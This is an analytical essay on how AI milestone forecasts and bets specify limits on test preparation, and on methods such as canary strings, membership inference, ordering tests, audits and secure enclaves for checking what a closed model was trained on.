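
Two forum users argued over the ten-exam limit after Google released its Gemini models in December 2023. One pointed out that the limit was there "in black and white" and said that changing it would be unfair to people who had forecast a late date because of it. This user also saw a model's need for so much data as a sign that it wasn't general. The other had suggested testing a model on an SAT written after its training data ended. That would have ruled out memorized answers, but it would have violated another part of the question, which called for an exam from about 2015 to 2020. After learning of the ten-exam limit, the second user expected the question to resolve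 later and thought less of its criteria.

So a well-informed person had formed a view of the question without knowing one of its main conditions. Other forum users suspected that many forecasters had done the same. Summaries made the condition easy to miss. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) described the question as being about the "first AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and mentioned the limits on practice only in a remark about excessive training.

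A crowd's forecast is hard to interpret when some members apply the fine print and others don't. Suppose there is an 80% chance that some system will have the required abilities by a certain date, but only a 10% chance that the developer of such a system will be able to show that it kept SAT exams out of the training data. A forecaster who reads the text literally should answer 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%, and one who considers only ability should answer 80%. If half the crowd gives each answer, the average is 44%, which matches neither group's forecast.

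By February 2026, Metaculus had removed the ten-exam limit from the criteria, though it is unclear when or why. The rest of the SAT item remained, as did the limit of 100 hours on Montezuma's Revenge. Removing the ten-exam limit made the question much easier to settle, but forecasts from before and after the change are for somewhat different questions, so a shift in the expected date no longer reflects only what people think about AI.

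The median forecast in October 2025 was October 17, 2027. The question was still open in March 2026, when Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) summarized a post by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. By then, forecasters expected weakly general AI later than they had before ChatGPT came out, even though models had improved enormously since. The later date makes more sense if forecasters had begun to pay attention to the question's details, or doubted that anyone would bother to run the tests, than if the forecast tracked general ability.

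Mollick's post also shows how people settle such a question informally. It credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But the question requires one system to pass every test, and these are three different models. A later model might well pass those three tests, but someone would have to test it.

### What "unified" leaves out

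The text explains "unified" by example. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game. It must not be a set of subsystems "cobbled together".

One forum user found a way around this. A developer could take a language model such as GPT-5 and fine-tune it on SAT-style mathematics, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The same weights would handle every task, so nobody could point to a separate part that played the game, and the model could still talk about what it was doing. Another user replied that nobody seemed to be doing this. That may be true, but it reflects developers' interests, and the clause would still allow it.

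Compare three systems that could each pass all four tests:

| System | Is it "unified"? | Is it evidence of general ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Four specialized programs behind a menu | No | Very little |
| One network fine-tuned for the four tests | Yes | Little beyond what the network could do before |
| A general model that writes its own game-playing program during the test | Unclear, since the new program is arguably a subsystem | A good deal |

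The clause gives the right result for the first system, but it lets in the second and casts doubt on the third. It restricts how a system's parts fit together, which has little to do with how much its developers prepared it. A surprise fifth test would be a better safeguard, because nobody could fine-tune a model for it in advance.

The Turing test practically requires preparation. Companies train their chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, so a judge can ask how to make a chemical weapon and recognize the machine by its polite, lecturing refusal. Metaculus administrators interpreted the Loebner standard as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, who would think of such tricks. To pass, a developer would have to train a model to pretend to be human, and most companies have no reason to sell a model like that. A system could therefore have all the relevant abilities and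 still fail because nobody had prepared it for the test.

Undefined words cause similar trouble in another Metaculus question, about when an AI could build a programming system that can itself write, "from scratch", a program that learns to transcribe speech. Forum users disagreed about whether existing models already met the condition. A coding model can download public speech recordings and write a standard training script of fewer than 100 lines. This is enough if "from scratch" only means that the AI writes the code itself, but the task is far harder if the AI must invent a new type of network. The question's background text suggests an interest in AI that improves itself, which would fit the harder reading, but the condition doesn't require the new system to be any better than existing ones.

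### One hundred hours of play

The 100-hour limit on Montezuma's Revenge is easier to apply because a tester who controls the game can enforce it without seeing any training data. At the game's 60 frames per second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames, which software can count even if the game runs faster than normal. MineRL's organizers gave their entrants a similar allowance of 111 hours.

One forum user thought the question would be far too easy without this item. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a much tighter limit of 30 minutes, and its forecasters at one time expected an AI to meet it by April 2026.

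But the clause counts only play, just as ARC-AGI-3's score counts only moves. Under the clause, a model could still qualify if it had read dozens of written guides to this 1984 game before its first move. In 2020, people working on the game mostly trained networks that started with no knowledge of it, so hours of play were a fair measure of experience. The limit is still useful for language models because it prevents a developer from achieving the result through centuries of simulated practice, as OpenAI did with Dota 2.

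### How surveys limited practice

Surveys of experts have used similar limits since 2016, when the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists to predict when AI would reach 32 milestones. She asked the same questions of a mostly different group in 2022. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the two sets of answers. Six of the milestones limit what a system may practice on or know beforehand:

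| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Median forecast in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played (about 50,000) | 2024–25 | 2032 |
| Play a randomly chosen game as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes | 2026 | 2032 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of training | 2021 | 2027 |
| Learn to sort lists much longer than any in the training set | 2021 | 2027 |
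| Recognize an object in real scenes after seeing one labeled picture of it | 2024 | 2027 |
| Beat the best Atari players without game-specific knowledge | 2026 | 2027 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast for these milestones moved later by a median of six years, compared with three years for the whole list. Experts in 2022 therefore typically thought that learning from little practice was as many years away as experts in 2016 had thought. They may have concluded that recent progress came from more data and not from faster learning. Alexander suggests instead that people asked about a hard problem tend to give whatever number of years sounds reasonable, regardless of the date.

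Other answers suggest that many respondents didn't think hard about the wording. The 2022 group predicted that AI wouldn't be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although a program had already beaten a former champion in 2019. In the 2016 survey, the median date for machines outdoing people at all work was 2061 when the question was asked one way and 2138 when it was asked another. Careful limits on practice can't improve a forecast much if respondents pay little attention to them.

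The limits do matter when someone has to grade the milestones, a task Alexander calls hard and subjective. Go is the clearest example. Programs had beaten the best players by 2017 after training on millions of games, so only the 50,000-game limit keeps this milestone open. A grader could count the games a program played against itself if its developers published the figure. It is less clear whether studying the record of someone else's game or reading a book on Go strategy should count toward the limit. Companies also gain little from training a champion on 50,000 games, so the milestone may stay open long after somebody could have met it.

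The condition "without game-specific knowledge" has become harder to apply since 2016, when it described a program whose engineers had not coded in the rules or strategy of a particular game. A language model may have no such code but still have learned from its training text where the keys are in Montezuma's Revenge. The wording allows two readings, so a grader has to decide whether it rules out only what engineers put in deliberately or any knowledge of the game the system starts with.

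The judges who graded the list counted the sorting milestone as met in 2022, apparently by ChatGPT. OpenAI had not published that model's training data, so the judges couldn't have known how long the longest list in it was. They probably decided that the model could sort long lists and that this was good enough.

### Predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, made ten predictions about AI in January 2026. Two concern video games and set detailed limits on preparation. She considers games a good way to measure how well an agent learns over several hours without software written for the game, so some kinds of help would make the test invalid.

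She gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. The model could have no special fine-tuning and could use only a generic harness, with no more "hand-holding" than the one in Claude Plays Pokemon, a project in which Anthropic's models play the game. Naming an existing harness as the upper limit was a good choice, because anyone can compare a new harness with it instead of arguing about what "generic" means.

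Cotra scored the predictions on August 13 and counted this one as achieved. Claude Opus 4.7 had finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which she thought was not very far from what a ten-year-old would need.

She also compared the computation involved, estimating that a child's brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second and that a leading model uses perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At those rates, a child's brain performs 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations in fifty hours of play, enough for the model to process 450 million tokens, or 2,500 for each second of play. On this basis she judged the model significantly more efficient at learning the game. Both figures are rough, and the comparison leaves out what either player learned beforehand.

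That omission matters because the Pokémon prediction doesn't bar game guides from the training data. Pokémon Red came out in 1996, and the web is full of maps and walkthroughs for it. The prediction does bar special fine-tuning. In scoring it, though, Cotra enforced the limits she could see, mainly those on time and computing, and didn't explain how anyone could confirm that Anthropic had done no such fine-tuning. The result is good evidence that a model can carry out a very long task in a simple harness, but weaker evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar game.

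Cotra gave a 20% chance to her harder prediction, that an AI would win at Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player with 50 hours of practice. She assumed that the model had not trained on guides to the game and that nobody had fine-tuned it to play well. It would use a generic harness and get about as much time to learn as the human. Outsiders can't check a model's training text for guides, but choosing the sequel partly made up for this, because there was much less to memorize about it than about the first game. That protection will weaken as players write more guides and newer models train on them.

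In August Cotra judged that no AI had done this. The best evidence came from Agentic STS, a project whose agents won 6 of 10 games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one, where their true win rate could still be as high as about 13%. The project used a harness highly optimized for this game, which the prediction forbids. Since the agents fell well short even with this extra help, nobody had to decide whether to disqualify them. They probably had less practice than the prediction allows, but she doubted that more would have brought them up to the level of a top player.

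Limits on preparation therefore need checking mainly when a system succeeds, so a milestone's author can leave the most laborious checks until then.

Another of Cotra's predictions limited human help during the work itself. It required an AI to turn a single paragraph of instructions into a visual novel, a simple game of reading and choosing, with at least two hours of play. Fable and OpenAI's Sol, which helped her score the list, pointed to games that their sellers advertised as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspected that people had given most of these much more guidance than one paragraph. She still leaned toward counting the prediction as achieved, because she thought a good generic harness could probably do it. She may be right, but this would settle the prediction with an estimate rather than a demonstration.

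The AI assistants were also unreliable at judging whether predictions had been met. Fable at first counted a prediction about AI making a coherent four-minute video as met. When Cotra asked for the best specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Requiring a named example before anyone declares success is an easy way to guard against such mistakes.

### The olympiad wager

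AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed publicly about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, quotes their terms from February 2022. Christiano gave an 8% chance that "an AI built before the IMO" would reach gold level under the contest's time limits by the 2025 IMO. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

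They had borrowed the idea from the IMO Grand Challenge, which also required developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky objected that this was a "real-world obstacle" that could keep a bet from being judged true after the ability existed. The requirement would have let outsiders confirm the date and inspect the system. But he was right that it could exclude a real success. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had released its 2025 system openly, so neither gold-level score would have counted.

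Traders began disputing the looser wording before the 2025 contest. One trader, AdamK, wanted to test OpenAI's new o3 models on the 2024 problems and count a gold-level score if OpenAI confirmed that the models had never seen the problems. Another, Eric Neyman, replied that a model finished after the 2024 contest was not built before it. AdamK's version relied on OpenAI's word about its training data, while Neyman's required only comparing the date the model was finished with the date of the contest. Christiano then wrote that he would judge by the 2025 contest alone.

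The market would resolve to "yes" if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. This let Yudkowsky, who had given the event the higher probability, settle the market in his own favor. Requiring Christiano's acknowledgment would have been safer, because an acknowledgment is more credible from the person who stands to lose by it.

OpenAI and Google both announced gold-level scores within a week of the exam in July 2025. That left very little time to train on the questions, so outsiders had reasonable evidence that the systems met the date condition even though they couldn't inspect them. Manifold resolved the market on December 9. Yudkowsky's forecast gave an AI at least twice the chance of reaching gold level that Christiano's did, so the result favors Yudkowsky's view by a factor of at least two. If no AI had reached gold level, the result would have favored Christiano's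 view by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92/0.84), assuming Yudkowsky's figure was exactly 16%.

Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem by 2025. He set a rule in advance for identifying that problem, normally the sixth, although he would have preferred to choose it after seeing the exam. None of the gold-level systems solved the sixth problem in 2025, so the outcome he considered unlikely had not happened by the deadline.

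The date condition allowed developers to practice on old olympiad problems, as Google did. That wasn't a flaw in this bet, because it was about whether AI could win gold at all.

### Markets that rely on judgment

A market's author can also promise to use good judgment instead of writing a precise condition. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, another Manifold market, took its name and inspiration from the Metaculus question. One trader there predicted that no developer would remove SAT questions from a training run "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". The market could resolve to "yes" without that removal, because its author, Victor Li, promised to resolve it that way if Li believed that a system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed.

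This avoided the unverifiable clause, but the new terms were even less definite. When one trader asked whether a Turing test that nobody had run could count, Li only repeated the rule about expert agreement, and no one had specified how to count the experts. Another trader rejected the terms, saying that experts from the AI industry would be biased, and compared them to car salesmen. Li, who was also the judge, had bet on "no", expecting to consider the system weakly general but doubting that the experts would agree.

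*Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* uses judgment more carefully. The market allows any amount of "scaffolding", meaning any harness, so it doesn't need to ban any. If no AI had beaten the community and no test in the last quarter of 2025 had shown a failure, the author would estimate the probability that an existing AI could beat the community with four months of one engineer's time for fine-tuning and the harness. The AI would need a better average Brier score than the community over all of the site's yes-or-no questions.

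The market would then resolve to that probability. If the author settled on 40%, a "yes" share would pay 40% of its full value and a "no" share 60%. The author also promised not to trade in the market, which removes the conflict of interest that Li's market had.

Limiting the amount of preparation is a sensible alternative to forbidding it, since an ability that takes four months of engineering is closer to general than one that takes 400 people several years. A forum user applied a similar idea to the Turing test, guessing that less than $100,000 of further work after training would bring existing models to median human performance. But such limits don't count the preparation that a company has already built into its model. If OpenAI had spent years training a model on forecasting questions, an engineer might need only an afternoon to complete the preparation. And an estimate of the work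 needed is still one person's opinion unless someone does the work.

### Rewriting the SAT clause

A condition that nobody can verify may be worse than no condition. Metaculus dropped the ten-exam limit, the graders of the survey seem not to have enforced the limit on training lists, and Li replaced the Metaculus criteria with his own judgment and that of unnamed experts. Limits on dates, hours of play and harnesses have lasted better because a tester can observe them. But they have a drawback. Cotra notes that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI.

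The SAT clause could have used observable conditions from the start:

> The system scores at or above the 75th percentile of that year's students on the mathematics sections of three SAT exams. The developer publicly releases the exact version of the model under test before any student sits any of the exams. An independent tester announces the attempt in advance, runs each exam once from images of the questions, within the students' time limit, and publishes every score. The system has no internet access and uses a harness that the developer already offers to all customers. The attempt counts only if the tester can confirm all of these conditions.

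The clause relies on the release date, so nobody has to search the training data. Announcing the attempt in advance prevents a developer from trying 20 versions and reporting the best, and using three exams makes a lucky pass less likely. Naming a tester avoids a problem with the Metaculus question, which could stay open indefinitely if nobody chose to run its tests. The last sentence states who bears the burden of proof, which the original text left open. The clause still requires some trust, because a company could secretly change the model behind a version name.

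The new wording also gives something up. It lets a developer train on every SAT exam before the release date, and the original limit was supposed to test whether a system could learn from a few examples. A second clause could restore that by counting the examples during the test instead of during training:

> The tester writes a new kind of mathematics problem, gives the system ten worked examples, and then gives it 40 more problems. The system must score at least as high as the median of 100 students given the same examples and the same amount of time.

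Someone still has to judge whether the problems are of a new kind, and a model with broad mathematical training will start with an advantage over most students. But the tester can make sure the system gets exactly ten examples, which nobody could do with ten exams in a training set. Paying 100 students $50 each would cost $5,000, less than a fifth of the cost of ARC Prize's Standard run of GPT-6 Astra.

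## How can anyone check what a closed model was trained on?

The ten-exam limit in the Metaculus question was hard to enforce because outsiders couldn't count the SAT exams in anyone's training data. Every ban on preparing a closed model for a test has the same problem. Outsiders can look for traces of the data in the model's behavior, or rely on what its developer discloses or proves.

### Markers in the test files

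Before publishing a benchmark, some designers put a canary string, a long random code that should appear nowhere else, in every test file. Developers can then remove any document that contains the code before training. If a model can still recite the code, its training data must have included at least one document that contained it.

Researchers introduced the practice in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, and many later benchmarks included its canary string. According to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, several leading models have been able to reproduce the string, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This doesn't prove that those models trained on the tasks, because people also put the string in blog posts about AI evaluation, and a model may have trained only on those. A model that can't reproduce the string may still have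 trained on the tasks, since copies of the questions often circulate without it.

Google filters by looking for the text of benchmark questions, not for canary strings. The post's author considers this the weaker method. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it is stronger, because it catches copied questions even if the string has been removed, but would have preferred to use both. Using both seems right, since searching for a fixed string takes almost no extra work.

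Filters that match text miss reworded questions. Yang, Chiang and colleagues showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) that paraphrased or translated test questions passed through the usual filters, and that a model with 13 billion weights trained on such questions scored about as well as GPT-4 on the originals. Weinberg (2026), in *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data*, proposes putting imperceptible markers in text and code so that the owners can later prove a model trained on their work. Benchmark designers could use the same method, but the markers would have to survive rewording.

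### Reciting the answers

A more direct approach is to ask the model for the answers. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark that many sellers of training tasks imitate. OpenAI published this version of SWE-bench in August 2024 and reported its models' scores on it until February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why it stopped.

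The benchmark has 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the bug report didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

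OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

1. GPT-5 received a problem's ID, description, original fix and tests.
2. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details, and could change its approach after each one.
3. A judge model rated how much specific new information each reply contained.
4. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

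All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash received only a problem's ID and produced the corrected rule for valid usernames.

This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the fixes. It is weaker evidence that anyone trained them on the benchmark, because the fixes are also part of popular public software that developers use as training data anyway. OpenAI also doesn't report what share of the problems each model could recite, so nobody can use the results to correct a score. (Gemini's use of ARC's color code was a similar kind of evidence, except that nobody had asked for it.)

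Faulty tests made the contamination more damaging. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in at least 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests required details missing from the bug report, such as a particular function name. If a solver without inside knowledge failed all 82, it could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, compared with the best published score of 80.9%. A milestone set at 90% would therefore have rewarded models mainly for remembering the fixes.

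Anyone who can chat with a model can try this method, even if the model is closed. But it gives clear results only when the model recites something, and a model may have learned from a solution without being able to quote it. OpenAI now recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on it, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

### Membership inference

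Researchers use membership inference to try to detect training data that a model can't reproduce. The simplest version measures the probability the model assigns to each successive word of a text. Training on a text raises these probabilities, so a text that the model predicts unusually well may have been in its training data. Some texts are easy to predict even without training on them, so better versions adjust for this, for example by checking how well a second model predicts the same text.

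Researchers usually grade these methods by AUC, the chance that a method scores a random text from the training data higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tried five methods on open models with up to 12 billion weights. No method scored as high as 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. One reason is that pretraining normally uses each document only about once, among a vast number of others, so a single document leaves little trace. Another is that text outside the training data closely resembles text in it. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data.

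Duan and colleagues also explain why some earlier studies had reported better results. Those studies had compared older texts from the training data with newer texts from outside it, so their methods were partly detecting the age of the texts. The researchers also found that when they changed a few words in a training text, the methods classified it as unseen with high confidence.

A stronger method trains many extra models for comparison, which is expensive. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) applied this method to models with up to a billion weights, and its AUC still stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

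Fortunately, a milestone designer rarely needs to know about one question. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, found that the methods can work when they combine weak evidence from many documents. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate how much of a benchmark a model must have seen before such a combined test is likely to detect it:

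$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

Here *m* is the number of questions, and *e* is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. The constant 2.486 is for a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and catches real contamination 80% of the time. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.57 corresponds to an *e* of 0.25, and an AUC of 0.70 to an *e* of 0.74.

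| AUC on a single question | Smallest detectable share, 500 questions | Smallest detectable share, 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 44% | 14% |
| 0.70 | 15% | 5% |

If a model had trained on 100 of 500 questions, the weaker method would miss it about 70% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because in Shihab and colleagues' own experiments the formula gave the wrong sample size in all nine cases where they could check it properly. Their main advice still holds. A report of "no evidence of contamination" means little unless it also gives the chance that the test would have found some.

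Combined tests have a poor record on realistic benchmarks. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three methods on 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. One method compares the benchmark with similar text that the model has definitely not seen. It did well when such text was available but gave false positives when the two texts differed in style or subject. Another method generates its own comparison text, but a typical benchmark was too small for it to do this well.

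The third method, CoDeC, shows the model a different example from the same dataset before each question. The example usually helps if the dataset is new to the model, but often doesn't if the model has trained on it. CoDeC couldn't distinguish the part of a dataset that a model had trained on from a closely matched part that it hadn't. On leading commercial models, the methods could show only differences between model families. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical detection can't yet replace open records of the training data.

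### The order of the questions

One statistical test comes with a guarantee against false alarms. A benchmark's questions usually appear online in a fixed order that has no meaning. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer that order, whereas a model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test:

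1. Join all the questions in their published order and measure how probable the model finds the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions *n* times and measure the probability of each shuffled version.
3. Count the shuffled versions that the model finds more probable than the published one, and call this number *k*.

The chance of a result at least this extreme, if the model has never seen the file, is:

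$$p = \frac{k + 1}{n + 1}$$

Suppose a tester makes 99 shuffles and the model assigns the published order a higher probability than any of them. Then *p* = (0 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.01. If the model had not seen the file, each of the 100 orders would be equally likely to rank first, so the published order would do so 1% of the time. If three shuffles had ranked above it, *p* would be 0.04.

Getting a very small *p* would require a huge number of shuffles, so the team also designed a faster version. It divides the questions into about 50 blocks, compares the result for the published order with the average for shuffled orders in each block, and combines the comparisons.

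To check the method, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on data that included between 1 and 100 copies of each of ten benchmarks. The test detected all seven benchmarks that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In further trials, it began to work reliably at about four copies.

Oren and colleagues applied the test to well-known open models and found little sign of widespread contamination. But *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports that the same test flagged every open model except one on a different set of benchmarks. Both results may be correct, but the guarantee fails if the published order isn't random, for example because similar questions are next to each other. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 parts of the benchmark MMLU had this problem. Designers could prevent it by shuffling their questions before publication and announcing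 that they had done so.

The test also requires the probability the model assigns to a given text, which companies with closed models often don't provide. It detects only word-for-word copies in the published order, so it can't detect that a model was trained on the questions separately.

### Traces of reinforcement learning

Developers often use reinforcement learning to have a model practice one question at a time. Chen and colleagues showed experimentally how well this works on a task family, and it is also the training stage that outsiders find hardest to examine. Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning rewards a right answer reached by any route, so practicing a question need not make its wording more predictable to the model.

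Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, made the first systematic study of this problem. Their method relies on the tendency of rewarded practice to lock a model into one line of reasoning:

1. The tester asks the model to solve a problem and records how uncertain it is at each word.
2. The tester shows the model its own solution and asks for a different one.
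3. The tester compares the two records of uncertainty. If they are very similar, the model probably practiced on the problem.

On two models with 7 billion weights, the method had average AUCs of 0.70 and 0.64. Existing methods scored between 0.42 and 0.59, so they were close to guessing. The new method needs only the probabilities of the few most likely next words, which some companies provide.

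*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's internal activity instead. It deletes the key information from a question and measures how much that activity changes, compared with the change for similar questions. The best AUC was 0.80. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen problems, the method correctly flagged 46% of the seen ones. If a model had been trained on 10 of a benchmark's 100 questions, the method would flag four or five of those 10 and four or five of the other 90, so about half of its flags would be wrong.

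Even that may be optimistic, because Gwak and colleagues used only 60 problems per model and took all the unseen ones from a single 2026 contest. The seen problems came from each model's own training data, so the method may have partly detected where a problem came from rather than whether the model had seen it. Duan and colleagues criticized other methods that had similarly detected the date. Outsiders also can't observe a closed model's internal activity.

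Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that later reinforcement learning can also weaken the traces of earlier contamination. A clean result is therefore especially weak evidence that a reasoning model wasn't trained on the test.

### Comparing a test with its neighbors

A tester who has only the model's answers can compare its score on a famous test with its scores on similar tests that nobody would bother to prepare for. GSM1k did this for school mathematics. The comparison takes less work with a test from the blogger Simon Willison, who asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a format that describes pictures in code. The request became so well known that people suspected companies of training for it.

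Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, combined eight animals with six vehicles and had seven companies' models draw each of the 48 combinations three times. Another model graded the 1,008 pictures on a scale from 1 to 5. The experiment cost about $80. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48. After adjusting for difficulty, Castillo found that no company's model drew that combination significantly better than expected from its other pictures. The margins of error averaged about 0.6 points, so the experiment could have missed a small boost.

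The experiment is good evidence against heavy training on this one request. But Castillo points out that it can't detect training on SVG drawings in general, which Google openly does, because such training raises all 48 scores together. A model trained this way would look just like one that was good at drawing for some other reason.

### What developers have to publish

If a model's behavior reveals so little about its training data, the developer has to supply that information. According to *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023), developers could already give verifiable evidence about their data but tended to make general claims that nobody could check.

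Two laws now require somewhat more disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary, issued in July 2025, includes the main categories of data, the names of large public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind a generative AI system, including their sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted, personal or artificially generated material.

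Neither law requires a developer to report how many olympiad problems it used or how much its data overlap with a benchmark. A company could comply by disclosing that it used licensed and synthetic mathematics problems, whether it trained the model for one exam or on mathematics broadly. The summaries may help copyright holders, but they are unlikely to show whether a model has met a milestone.

Companies don't voluntarily disclose enough for outsiders to check what a closed model was trained on. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The 2025 edition used some new criteria, so part of the fall may reflect stricter marking.

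A milestone's author could instead ask a named executive to sign a statement about the particular test. The executive would state whether anyone at the company had trained the model on the questions, bought or generated similar tasks, or chosen between versions of the model by their scores on the test. Such a statement takes little effort and covers even the designers' intentions. Informal versions already exist. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, as writing "we do not hill climb on svg art", meaning that the company doesn't keep adjusting its models to improve at SVG art.

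Nobody outside a company can check an executive's denial that its model was trained on tasks resembling a given test. Even an honest executive may be mistaken, because a company that buys practice tasks from dozens of sellers may not know which tasks resemble the test. The denial would be more credible if it described how the company had searched for such tasks.

### Auditors and proof of training data

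An outside auditor who promises confidentiality could search the training data for the test questions, reworded copies and tasks of the same kind. This is the only direct way to measure how much a model was trained on a task family. But the auditor has to know that the company handed over the data it actually used.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a way to check this:

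1. Before training, the developer commits to the random numbers that will determine the model's starting weights and the order of the data. This makes it much harder to invent a false history later.
2. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals, as most developers do anyway.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the auditor the data, the code and all the saved copies.
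4. The auditor checks that each saved copy is unusually good at predicting the data it had supposedly just trained on. This effect is strongest immediately after training on the data and then fades, so it shows roughly when the model saw them.
5. The auditor repeats a few suspicious stretches of the training and compares the results with the saved copies.

The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the training computation, or $1.3 million on a $100 million run. The researchers tested them on small language models and describe them as a starting point, with no mathematical guarantee. The auditor also has to see the data and the weights, which are the company's most valuable secrets.

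The main weakness of the checks for milestones is that they will almost certainly miss a false history that differs from the true one in only a few items. If a developer hid 500 test questions in one of 1,000 stretches of training, an auditor who repeated ten stretches chosen at random would have a 1% chance of including the right one. Even heavy practice can be a tiny part of pretraining. At 300 tokens each, 600,000 mathematics problems come to 180 million tokens, less than 0.002% of a training set of 10 trillion. The same problems could make up most of a fine-tuning stage, where an auditor would be much more likely to notice them. The scheme is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training material.

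Cryptography might let a developer prove claims about a model without revealing secrets. A zero-knowledge proof convinces an auditor that a computer did a calculation correctly while keeping the numbers hidden. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a particular model produced an answer, that each step of training used the data the developer had committed to, and that the training had some narrower property. Proofs of training are most practical for fine-tuning, in which most of the model stays fixed, so they don't cover what the model learned earlier.

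Proving a complete training run still takes far too much computation for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a substitute that takes less. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. For the operations the researchers measured, a proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, and checking it took less than half a second. But the proof concerns how the finished model performs, and two models can perform equally well after very different training.

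*ZKPROV* (2025) comes closer to what a milestone needs, because it ties a model to a claimed dataset without proving every training step. But enforcing a ban on test preparation requires proof that the developer used nothing else. A certificate showing that a model was trained on an approved dataset doesn't rule out earlier practice on the test.

### A hidden model and a hidden test

Secure hardware can't reveal what a model trained on in the past, but it can prevent a test from adding to the problem. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. *TRUCE* (2024) and *Double Blind Evals* (2026) both describe using one to test a secret model on secret questions. The procedure is roughly as follows:

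1. The tester writes the questions and the marking software, using a mock version of the model's interface.
2. The processor signs a report that identifies the software in the sealed area. Both sides check the report before sending anything.
3. The company sends the encrypted weights and the tester sends the encrypted questions. Only the sealed area can decrypt them.
4. The model answers the questions there, the software marks them, and only the agreed results come out.

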